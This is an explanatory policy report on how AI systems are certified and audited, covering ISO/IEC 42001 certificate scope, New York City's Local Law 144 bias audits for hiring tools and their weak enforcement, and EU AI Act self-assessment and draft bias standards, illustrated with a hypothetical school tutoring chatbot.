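The certificate supports these conclusions only for activities inside its scope. In ISO's definitions, the "organization" can be just the part of a larger body that the management system covers, and "top management" is then whoever runs that part, so a department head could be the most senior person involved. The AIQI Consortium, an industry group, states in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* that a single department can count as the organisation. A new firm may be able to get a certificate before it is fully operational, if it can show its policies and procedures are in place.

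ISOQAR gives two sample scope statements. The first is for an organisation that only uses AI. It covers a hosted AI service that checks and reports sales and marketing data, "used exclusively by the tactical level operation managers" of the sales and marketing teams. The second is for an organisation that also develops an AI platform that its clients use.

Suppose the chatbot supplier obtains a certificate on the first pattern, for its marketing department, and puts "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its website. The district may assume that an auditor has looked at how the supplier develops its tutoring chatbot, but the tutoring team was outside the scope and may have no procedures at all. ISOQAR's guidance requires certifiers to confirm that the risk assessment extends to the boundaries of the certified activities. This check should catch risks that the marketing department has left out, but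 it does not bring the tutoring team into the audit. The general rules also forbid clients to imply that a certificate covers activities outside its scope, but a bare logo does not state the scope, so readers have to guess.

A narrow scope can also be useful. Speeki, which publishes guidance on the standard, suggests that an organisation may reasonably start with one and widen it later. A certificate limited to the tutoring chatbot and the team that develops it would be more useful to the district than one covering a large company's AI activities in general terms. The scope should name the product the district is buying and cover the supplier as a developer or provider, not only as a user.

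If the chatbot runs on a certified developer's model, the developer's certificate does not cover the instructions and filters the supplier has added. A certified supplier must control the outside products it relies on, but it largely decides how.

### What certificate holders claim

In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained the certificate from Schellman, an accredited American certification body (Anthropic, 2025). The company described it as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, which is close to what such an audit covers. It also listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements. The standard supports only the claim that Anthropic has procedures for testing and monitoring and applies criteria it has set for itself, but a reader could easily take the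 quoted wording to mean that Schellman had confirmed how Claude behaves.

Anthropic is more careful elsewhere. Its *Voluntary commitments* presents certifications as validation of the company's "risk frameworks" and lists the testing of new models separately. A help article lists the certificate among the credentials for Anthropic's commercial products and refers readers to another article for consumer products. A buyer should check the scope on the certificate itself, which Anthropic makes available through its Trust Center.

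Other holders describe their certificates with varying accuracy. Snowflake, which sells a cloud platform for data, accurately describes its certificate as recognising a commitment to a structured framework for managing AI. Anaplan, which makes business-planning software, says that any vendor can claim to be transparent and accountable, but fewer have an audited system that "actually proves those commitments". This overstates what an audit can show, which is that a vendor has procedures for keeping its commitments and was following them in the records the auditors saw.

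Certifiers' marketing can also blur the difference. DNV tells applicants in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* that a certificate demonstrates their commitment to "safe, responsible and ethical" AI. A busy purchasing officer will probably remember the word "safe" and overlook that the claim is about commitment.

### The case for certifying the process

The best argument for ISO/IEC 42001 is that a certificate for a supplier's procedures still applies after the supplier changes its model, whereas a certificate for a chatbot's behaviour may immediately be out of date. The supplier must reassess the risks when it makes a significant change, and auditors can check later whether it did.

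This argument is limited because the supplier judges which changes are significant, and about a year may pass before an auditor reviews that judgement. The AIQI Consortium notes that no widely adopted standard fully covers how to keep a model's performance consistent through retraining, so the auditor has little to compare the supplier's method with.

A management system also produces records that a product test would need. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* lists risk assessments, impact assessments, competence records, monitoring results and event logs among the documents to expect. An assessor who wanted to certify the chatbot for one use could take the intended use from the impact assessment and check the logs to see what pupils actually ask. The researchers who assessed the RIOT art installation had to work without such records.

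ISO/IEC 42006 allows this combination. A separate product certification scheme can include ISO/IEC 42001 certification and use the existing certificate to avoid repeating work. The product assessor could then spend more of the budget on testing the chatbot. A process audit can also check things that no test of the chatbot would reveal, such as whether teachers' complaints reach someone who can act on them.

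The main objection is that buyers will treat the certificate as a product guarantee. ISO evidently foresaw this, because it requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. But many buyers will see only the supplier's website, not the certificate. BSI sells a separate technical assessment of AI products, which suggests that the management certificate does not provide one. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), a Slovenian edition, shows that ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard. European buyers could therefore mistake it for the quality management standard written for the EU AI Act, which is a different document.

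The misreading could do more harm than a few bad purchases, because a supplier that gets full credit from districts for a management certificate has little reason to pay for tests that would reveal its chatbot's error rate for each group of pupils. A district can avoid this by giving some points for the certificate and none for the chatbot's accuracy or fairness until the supplier produces figures.

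## New York City's bias audits for hiring tools

A supplier can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without publishing its results for different groups. By contrast, Local Law 144 of 2021, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to publish such results for certain hiring software. Before using the software, an employer must have an outside auditor compare how it treats men and women and people of different races. The employer must repeat the audit every year. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), no other jurisdiction had required such audits of commercial software.

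### Which tools, which auditors, which data

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) and its 2023 rules apply to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. They cover such software only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which means that the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence. They apply to early screening as well as the final decision, but not to searches for people who have not yet applied.

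The employer or employment agency is responsible for the audit. A vendor may commission one for its customers but does not have to, mainly because the city can regulate local employers more easily than software companies based elsewhere.

An auditor cannot have been involved in developing, distributing or using the tool. During the audit, it cannot be on the staff of the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The city's first draft excluded only people involved in using or developing the tool. The client still chooses and pays the auditor, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, keeps no list of approved auditors. The auditor is a third party in ISO/IEC terms but does not need accreditation.

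The audit should normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates. If there are too few records, the auditor can use test data. The city's only requirement for test data is an explanation of where it came from. The auditor may not guess anyone's race or sex.

An employer may also rely on data pooled from several employers that use the same tool, if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The pooled data can come from employers hiring for different kinds of jobs, and there is no minimum contribution.

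The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website before using the tool. The summary includes the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of candidates and the results for each group, and the number of candidates whose race or sex is unknown. The employer must also state when it began using the tool, and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool.

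### The impact ratio

If 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and a tool selects 80 of the men and 45 of the women for interview, the selection rates are 40 per cent and 30 per cent. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the women's ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The auditor makes the same comparison between racial groups, and between combinations of race and sex, such as Black women and white men.

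American federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact on a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.8 does not prove whether a method illegally discriminates.

The women's ratio of 0.75 is below four-fifths, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the employer can publish the figure and keep using the tool. It could do the same with a ratio of 0.33, the lowest in one of the city's worked examples. DCWP tells employers that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

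The ratio is also imprecise in small samples. In this example, the margin of error around 0.75 runs from about 0.56 to 1.01, so the figures are consistent with either a serious disparity or none. The city does not require auditors to publish this range.

For tools that score candidates without selecting any, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 5/15, or 0.33.

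Pooling can hide a disparity too. In this invented example, one employer supplies a small part of the data.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| This employer | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.50 |
| All other employers | 780 of 1,950 | 770 of 1,950 | 0.99 |
| The pool | 800 of 2,000 | 780 of 2,000 | 0.98 |

The employer can publish the pooled impact ratio of 0.98, even though it selects men at twice the rate of women when it uses the tool. Its sample is too small to prove much, which is one reason to allow pooling. But a job applicant who reads the audit cannot tell that this employer's results look different.

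### Looking for the audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker would. After an hour's training, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

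Employers may send notices by email or post, and the students would have missed these because they did not apply for any jobs. The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. When a consumer organisation wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf, the replies revealed two audits that the search had missed. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

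Wright and colleagues found no published audit for about 95 per cent of these employers, but they say that nobody can know how many were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have sent its notices privately or posted its documents where nobody can find them. It may also have paid for an audit and hidden the result.

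The words "substantially assist" leave each employer to decide for itself whether its tool needs an audit, and outsiders cannot check because they cannot see how the tool's score is weighted. If two employers buy the same tool, one that gives its score a weight of 55 per cent and a manager's rating 45 per cent needs an audit, while one that reverses the weights does not. The law firm Fisher Phillips' article *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt as long as human managers play the predominant role.

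Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers. The 18 published audits would mean 90 per cent compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but only 9 per cent if 200 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Silence is ambiguous in the same way in Ronald Dye's model of voluntary disclosure. Making the audit compulsory should have removed the ambiguity, but it cannot while employers decide whether the law covers them.

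Some employers are probably hiding bad results. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

An employer has a clear motive to withhold its audit results, since a published ratio of 0.75 could become evidence in a discrimination case. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case could cost much more, but the settlement they cite was for $365,000, less than the theoretical maximum fine, so their argument depends on the fine being unlikely.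 As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

### What the auditors said

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted it said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow its scope. In public comments on the draft rules, industry also asked the city to keep the "substantially assist" test, which civil society groups asked it to drop.

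Auditors often had difficulty getting data. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often has the records and may refuse to release them. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". Another auditor's client had no data on candidates' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. Some auditors inferred race or sex from names, which the city forbids.

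Auditors also have wide discretion over which records to use. One told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Auditors denied doing this, but a reader could not detect it from the published ratios. The city also leaves auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*).

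The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor was. Some only calculated the ratios, some also advised clients on how to improve them, and others prepared clients for an audit but refused to be called auditors. Several worked for companies they already had a relationship with. Some employers had assigned the audit to another of their own departments, although the city's rules exclude the employer's staff. A certification scheme would normally settle these questions before issuing any certificates.

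### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports, from 11 auditors and a total of 31 employers and vendors. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. The earlier study had found only 9 low ratios out of 386, but it counted individual ratios rather than audits, so the two results are less contradictory than they appear. A full audit can report 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations of the two. With so many ratios, some of them for tiny groups, even a fair tool may produce a low one by chance. The 53 per cent is therefore not the share of tools that discriminate.

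Missing information makes the ratios harder to trust. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some candidates. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far these candidates could change each result. Suppose the example of 200 men and 150 women also included 30 candidates of unknown sex. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45/180, or 25 per cent, and their ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.63. If it selected all 30 women, the ratio would rise to 1.04.

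When the researchers applied this method to the audits with enough information, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The 70 per cent figure assumes the worst case for each group, which will seldom be true. When they instead assumed that the unknown candidates had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent.

Test data caused worse problems, though only 16 per cent of the reports used it. One auditor had generated candidates' scores with a random-number function. An audit of random scores will usually find little bias, however the tool treats real candidates. In another case, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

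Some auditors added their own verdicts. One declared that tools had "passed" its standards, even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of candidates. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A job seeker or buyer could easily mistake such a pass for a certificate, although the city has no standard for a tool to pass.

### The Comptroller's audit and what followed

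In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed employers. RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas DCWP had found one.

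According to the Comptroller's summary, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had the most trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. The department relied on complaints, but candidates who do not know that software has screened them have no reason to complain.

DCWP promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits, so it gains if employers expect tougher enforcement. But there are other signs of change. Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, became head of DCWP in early 2026, and the department has received more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts more aggressive enforcement across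 the department's work. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

More inspectors could find employers that plainly use a covered tool without an audit, but they will have a harder time with an employer that says its managers give the score slightly less weight than their own opinion. State legislators have proposed bills that would close this loophole and let candidates sue both employers and vendors. Since January 2026, Illinois has taken a more direct approach by prohibiting discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and requiring employers to give notice of AI use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

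### A first attempt

One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the better ones. The comparison is partly fair, because the city created a market for bias audits where there had hardly been one and gave every auditor the same basic calculation. Gerchick and colleagues could compare 116 audits only because of that common measure. Readers can learn more about results for different groups from even a poor audit than from most model cards.

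The law may also have discouraged employers from using hiring tools. Some avoided them altogether, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether candidates benefit, because human recruiters may be more biased than the software, and the city does not require recruiters to be audited. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research body where Groves works, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of outside auditing that made hiring fairer.

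The audit covers race and sex but not disability or age, and better enforcement would not fix that. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a federal case in which the government alleged that a tutoring company's software rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and the company settled. If a tool rejected older men and older women at equal rates, its impact ratio for sex could still be a perfect 1. Disability would be harder to add than age, because many candidates do not disclose a disability and each condition may affect only a few people. The city already lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Wright and colleagues found that audits omitted 20 per cent of ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

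The audit also does not examine whether the tool can identify good employees. Consumer Reports describes a reporter who answered all of an AI interview tool's questions in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. A tool that picked candidates at random would be useless to an employer, but with enough candidates its impact ratios would all be close to 1. A tool that predicted job performance well might have a ratio of 0.75 because of real differences between the groups of people who happened to apply. This is another conflict between measures of fairness. Under federal discrimination law, an employer with a ratio that low often has to justify its selection method, but a Local Law 144 audit need not contain any evidence that would help.

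## The EU AI Act: self-assessment against standards still being written

New York City requires an outside audit of one kind of software. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to many more uses and deals with accuracy and human oversight as well as bias. But most developers will judge for themselves whether they have met its requirements, and the technical standards that should spell out those requirements are mostly unfinished.

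The Act's main requirements concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The rest serve sensitive uses listed in Annex III under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Once the rules apply, a developer will need a CE mark, the mark already used on products such as kettles, to sell a high-risk system in the EU.

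Suppose the supplier of the mathematics chatbot wants to sell it to a public school authority in Ireland. A chatbot that only answers pupils' questions may fall outside Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. If it also marks their work and uses the marks to decide what they study next, it is probably high-risk, because the list includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes to steer a pupil's learning.

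### From the requirements to the CE mark

The Act calls the supplier the "provider" and the school authority the "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 10* page sets out the provider's duties on data, which come close to what the buyer wants to know. Training and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and must reflect the place and setting of use as far as the intended purpose requires. The provider must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" against them. A provider that had tested its chatbot only on fluent adults would struggle to defend that choice, but Article 10 does not specify how many language learners a sample needs to be sufficiently representative.

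The European Commission's *Article 15* similarly requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for particular groups. This would improve on the American FactSheets, more than half of which contained no performance results. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy, so a provider can declare 95 or 80 per cent and argue that either is appropriate.

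The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it. A teacher using the chatbot should be able to notice that it has moved a pupil to easier work, understand its limits well enough to question the decision, and reverse it. The provider must also run a quality management system and keep technical documentation covering the system's design, data, risks and test results. National authorities can demand this documentation, but buyers have no general right to see it.

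Most providers then follow a procedure called internal control, which takes up less than a page in *Annex VI*. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that its design process and its monitoring of the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and, for most Annex III uses, enters the system in an EU database.

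In ISO/IEC terms, this is a supplier's declaration. A buyer who treats the CE mark as a certificate will be wrong about most Annex III systems. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, importers and distributors must check for the mark and the declaration but do not have to test the system.

### When an outsider has to look

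A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to check products against EU law. The European Commission's *Article 43* determines when a provider needs one.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, where standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
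| The other seven areas of Annex III | The provider |
| Products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own safety law requires |

Software that sorts job applicants, scores borrowers or grades pupils needs no outside assessor under the Act. *Recital 125* gives the reason that professional certifiers have experience of product safety, while these systems carry different risks. It limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven high-risk areas, but must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the assessments.

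When a notified body takes part, its work is much closer to what a buyer would understand as certification. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of the particular AI system, and then carries out surveillance. It can get access to the training and test data, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years.

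Progress on standards could reduce outside assessment. A company that sells face recognition must use a notified body while the relevant standards are missing. Once they exist and the company applies them in full, it can choose internal control instead. (For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public authority takes the notified body's place.) Similarly, if a product's safety law lets manufacturers assess themselves by following harmonised standards, they keep that option when they add AI, provided they also follow standards covering all the AI requirements.

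A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after sale, changes the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial. The supplier of a chatbot that changes every month will have to decide which updates are substantial, and under internal control nobody checks that decision before the update reaches pupils.

### What a harmonised standard does

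To find out what "appropriate" accuracy means, a provider will look for a harmonised standard. The Commission requests such a standard, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write it, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the cited standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*.

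The presumption means that if the Irish supplier follows a cited standard on data, an inspector who doubts the chatbot's compliance has to show what is wrong. A supplier that uses its own method has to persuade the inspector that the method was good enough. Standards are voluntary, but few companies will want to have that argument when they could avoid it by following the standard.

The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, a deadline the standards bodies missed by a wide margin. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes how the standards bodies' technical board tried to catch up. In September 2025 the board stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. In October it adopted exceptional measures, including letting some standards skip the usual final vote after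 a successful public consultation.

The standards bodies adopted EN 18286, on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as the first in a wider set.

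Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 concerns how an organisation works, but their aims differ. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in the European standard means compliance with the whole Act, which is product safety law, whereas an organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 largely sets its own objectives. Following EN 18286 gives a provider a presumption of conformity only for its quality management system. Providers still have no cited standard to follow on representative data, accuracy or human oversight.

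Those standards are at the consultation stage or earlier. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, went out for comment in May 2026, as did CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on the logs a system must keep. In Germany, the consultation on the risk management draft ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to the standards body DIN (2026). The draft on bias, prEN 18283, opened for comment in October.

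### The draft standard on bias

*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025) quotes the legal phrases, such as "to the best extent possible", that the drafters have to turn into something a company can apply. James Davenport leads the working group on the bias standard, and the group began the project in November 2024.

*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes the resulting process. The provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Language is one of those grounds, so the chatbot's supplier would have to consider pupils still learning English. For each risk, the provider then chooses and justifies a fairness measure. Before testing, it sets how much error it will tolerate. It records all of this in a "bias profile" in the technical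 documentation.

The draft therefore lets the provider choose both the measure and the limit. It acknowledges that no system can do best on every measure of fairness at once. The scope of DIN (2026) includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", so what counts as a problem depends partly on the companies' own specification.

Fixing the tolerance in advance is still useful, because a supplier that had set a limit of five percentage points on the gap between learners and fluent speakers could not quietly raise it after a bad result. The supplier could still choose 25 points at the outset, but it would have to record its reasons, which an inspector might later read.

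The draft also rightly requires a provider to show that a system is acceptable, rather than presuming it is until someone proves otherwise. Suppose a chatbot gets 3 per cent of answers wrong for 900 fluent speakers and 6 per cent wrong for 100 learners. The measured gap is three points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to 8 points, so the provider can't show that it is within the five-point limit, even though nobody can show that it exceeds it. If the provider tests 1,000 learners and finds the same error rates, the range narrows to 1.2 to 4.8 points, and it can claim to have met the limit. The rule therefore gives providers a reason to test enough people from small groups.

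Suppliers must test the data and the system's outputs, but testing real-world outcomes is only recommended. The chatbot's supplier would have to compare the answers it gives learners with those it gives fluent speakers, but would not have to find out whether the learners fell behind.

Napolitano's example of job advertisements on Facebook shows how much depends on the choice of measure. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93 per cent of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6 per cent of the time, although the listings targeted neither sex. Facebook's owner, Meta, told the French equality regulator that the system tries to reach the people most interested. The regulator found discrimination, and Meta rejected the finding. Annex III covers AI that targets job advertisements, so a provider in Meta's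 position might one day use that defence in a bias profile to justify its chosen measure.

The standard may change before publication. Its drafters could add minimum limits for particular uses, although a limit that suits credit scoring might not suit an AI tutor. A more modest improvement would be to set a default measure for each common use and let providers depart from it if they explain why.

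### Later dates and a shortage of assessors

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The delay is partly due to late standards and the late appointment of national authorities, according to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act that the EU adopted in July 2026.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

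Systems already on the market before these dates do not have to meet the requirements until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the supplier launches its chatbot in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, a private school could use it indefinitely without the chatbot meeting the requirements, and the Irish authority could do so for more than two and a half years. The supplier will probably replace the underlying model much sooner, though, and that may well count as a significant change.

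The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

One amendment should make bias easier to measure. Auditors in New York often did not know candidates' race or sex, and in Europe data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health. Providers of high-risk systems could already use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data would do and they followed strict safeguards. The Omnibus extends that permission to other systems and to general-purpose models, but states that for these it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

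Notified bodies may be scarce when the rules begin to apply. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries are behind in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies. As a temporary fix, the Omnibus lets bodies that already assess products under the listed safety laws assess the AI in those products too, if their existing designation shows that they meet certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

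The Omnibus introduces a list of codes for the kinds of AI a body may assess. Systems built on general-purpose models have their own code, and AI agents fall under another, for emerging technologies. The legislators evidently expect outside bodies to assess such systems eventually, at least inside products. The list has three codes for biometrics, covering remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition, but none for any other Annex III use.

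### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for the model underneath the chatbot. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They do not carry out a conformity assessment or apply a CE mark to the model.

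Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers can rely on the code if the Commission finds it adequate, but unlike a harmonised standard, it gives no presumption of conformity.

The code's transparency chapter contains a model documentation form, similar to a model card. Its fields include the model's size, release date, input and output types, training process, data sources and energy use. Under intended uses, the developer can describe either the uses it has in mind or those it restricts. It must also describe the kinds of system others can build the model into, such as conversational assistants or decision-support tools. The chatbot's supplier would learn almost nothing from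 an answer like "education and customer support" about whether the model is suitable for helping eleven-year-olds with fractions.

The form asks developers to describe any methods they used to deal with identifiable biases in the training data, but not to report error rates by group. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request this description. The form does not require developers to share it with companies that build on the model, although those companies do receive the answers on intended uses. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but does not oblige them to.

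Developers of the most powerful models, which may pose "systemic risk" under the Act, must also evaluate their models, reduce risks and report serious incidents. Under the code's safety chapter, they are generally expected to involve independent outside evaluators. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chatbot's unequal explanations fall well outside these categories.

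The supplier must therefore show that the model suits a school. The amended Act helps somewhat by requiring a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this duty. Developers that release general-purpose models under open-source licences are not exempt. A five-person firm could use this duty to get information missing from the model card, although it may still have to argue with a much larger company over trade secrets.

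A school authority can take on the same burden unintentionally. If it buys an ordinary office chatbot and uses it to grade pupils, it changes the chatbot's intended purpose and can become the provider of a high-risk system.

### Can developers mark their own work?

The first argument for self-assessment is that it costs less. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. These estimates look low, since marking enough tutoring sessions to compare four groups of pupils could alone cost $12,000. But higher testing costs would give a small firm even more reason to avoid paying an assessor as well.

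Self-assessment is faster than outside review. If a notified body had to assess every hiring tool, credit model and tutoring system, companies would have to wait for assessors who do not yet exist. The provider also knows its system best and can begin testing long before release.

Providers that assess themselves are still responsible for meeting the rules. A company that breaks its duties on a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. New York's fines are far smaller. Under a new EU directive on product liability, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, courts must presume that software is defective if it broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question. People can claim compensation under the directive for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not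 for a worse mathematics lesson or a rejected job application, for which they must rely mainly on equality law.

National market surveillance authorities provide the outside check after a system is sold. They can demand its technical documentation and, in some circumstances, its data and source code, and they can order the provider to withdraw it. ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* identified 41 of these authorities across 30 European countries. Their number matters less than how many qualified staff they have and how actively they look for violations, as New York's weak enforcement suggests.

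The provider's judgement also affects which systems are checked. A provider can conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. It must document this and register the system. Authorities can therefore see who has claimed the exemption, which nobody in New York can do. The Omnibus reduced the information in the registration, and a provider that decides its product was never on the Annex III list makes no entry in the register.

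Europeans have long trusted self-assessment for ordinary electrical goods such as kettles, whose makers can apply the CE mark in the EU without a notified body. The system works tolerably well. The kettle standard has a pass mark, so any competent laboratory can buy the kettle and catch a false declaration. The draft standard on bias has no pass mark and lets suppliers choose their own limits. Self-assessment and self-chosen limits are each defensible, but together they leave very little for an outsider to enforce. An inspector who finds a gap of 20 points between learners and fluent speakers, for example, would have to argue about whether the supplier should have tolerated it.

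The people who set the rules are also hard to hold to account. *Standardised bias?*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, questions whether standards bodies have the legitimacy to settle matters of fundamental rights. A complainant to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, called AI standard-setting "heavily unbalanced" and wanted to know which organisations the experts work for. Trade unions and equality bodies can comment on drafts, but large companies can more easily pay staff to spend years on committees. Even reading a draft can be expensive. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the one on risk management.

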